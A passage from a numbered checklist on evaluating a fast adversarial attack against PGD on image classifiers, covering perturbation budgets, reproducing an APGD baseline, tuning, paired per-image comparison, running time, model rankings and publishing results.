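2. Fix the norm, the budget and the pixel scale. After each attack, check every altered image on the original scale to confirm that it stays within the budget and the valid pixel range.
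3. Include adversarially trained networks as well as undefended ones. Use several budgets, including some at which the slow attack leaves roughly 20% to 80% of the images correct. A claim about ranking also needs many networks, trained in the different ways that the fast attack will have to rank.
4. Reproduce a published result with the baseline program. For example, a single 100-step run of APGD with cross-entropy should leave about 61.7% correct on Carmon2019. If the result is several points away, find out why before continuing.
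5. Tune PGD on images outside the test sample. Try step sizes such as ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε, and make sure the steps can cover the full range of 2ε after a random start. Double the number of steps to see whether PGD finds more errors.
6. Compare the attacks with the same loss and the same number of queries. If the new attack works best with a particular loss, try that loss in PGD too.
7. Run both attacks on the same images. Count an image as broken if the network misclassifies it at any step of any run, and let both attacks stop at the first success.
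8. Save one row per image, recording whether the network classified it correctly before the attack, whether each attack broke it and how many queries each attack used.
9. Report the four counts of agreement and disagreement, the difference in accuracy with its paired standard error, and the accuracy that remains when both attacks are combined.
10. Measure running time on the same hardware. Where PGD has a fixed step size and no momentum, add cycle detection. Plot accuracy against computation for both attacks, because one may be better after 20 steps and the other after 500.
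11. For a claim about ranking, report every pair of models that the two attacks put in a different order. Compare both rankings with the one from clean accuracy and with the one from a stronger test such as AutoAttack.
12. Publish the settings, the code, the random seeds and the results for each image, so that other researchers can check a surprising figure.
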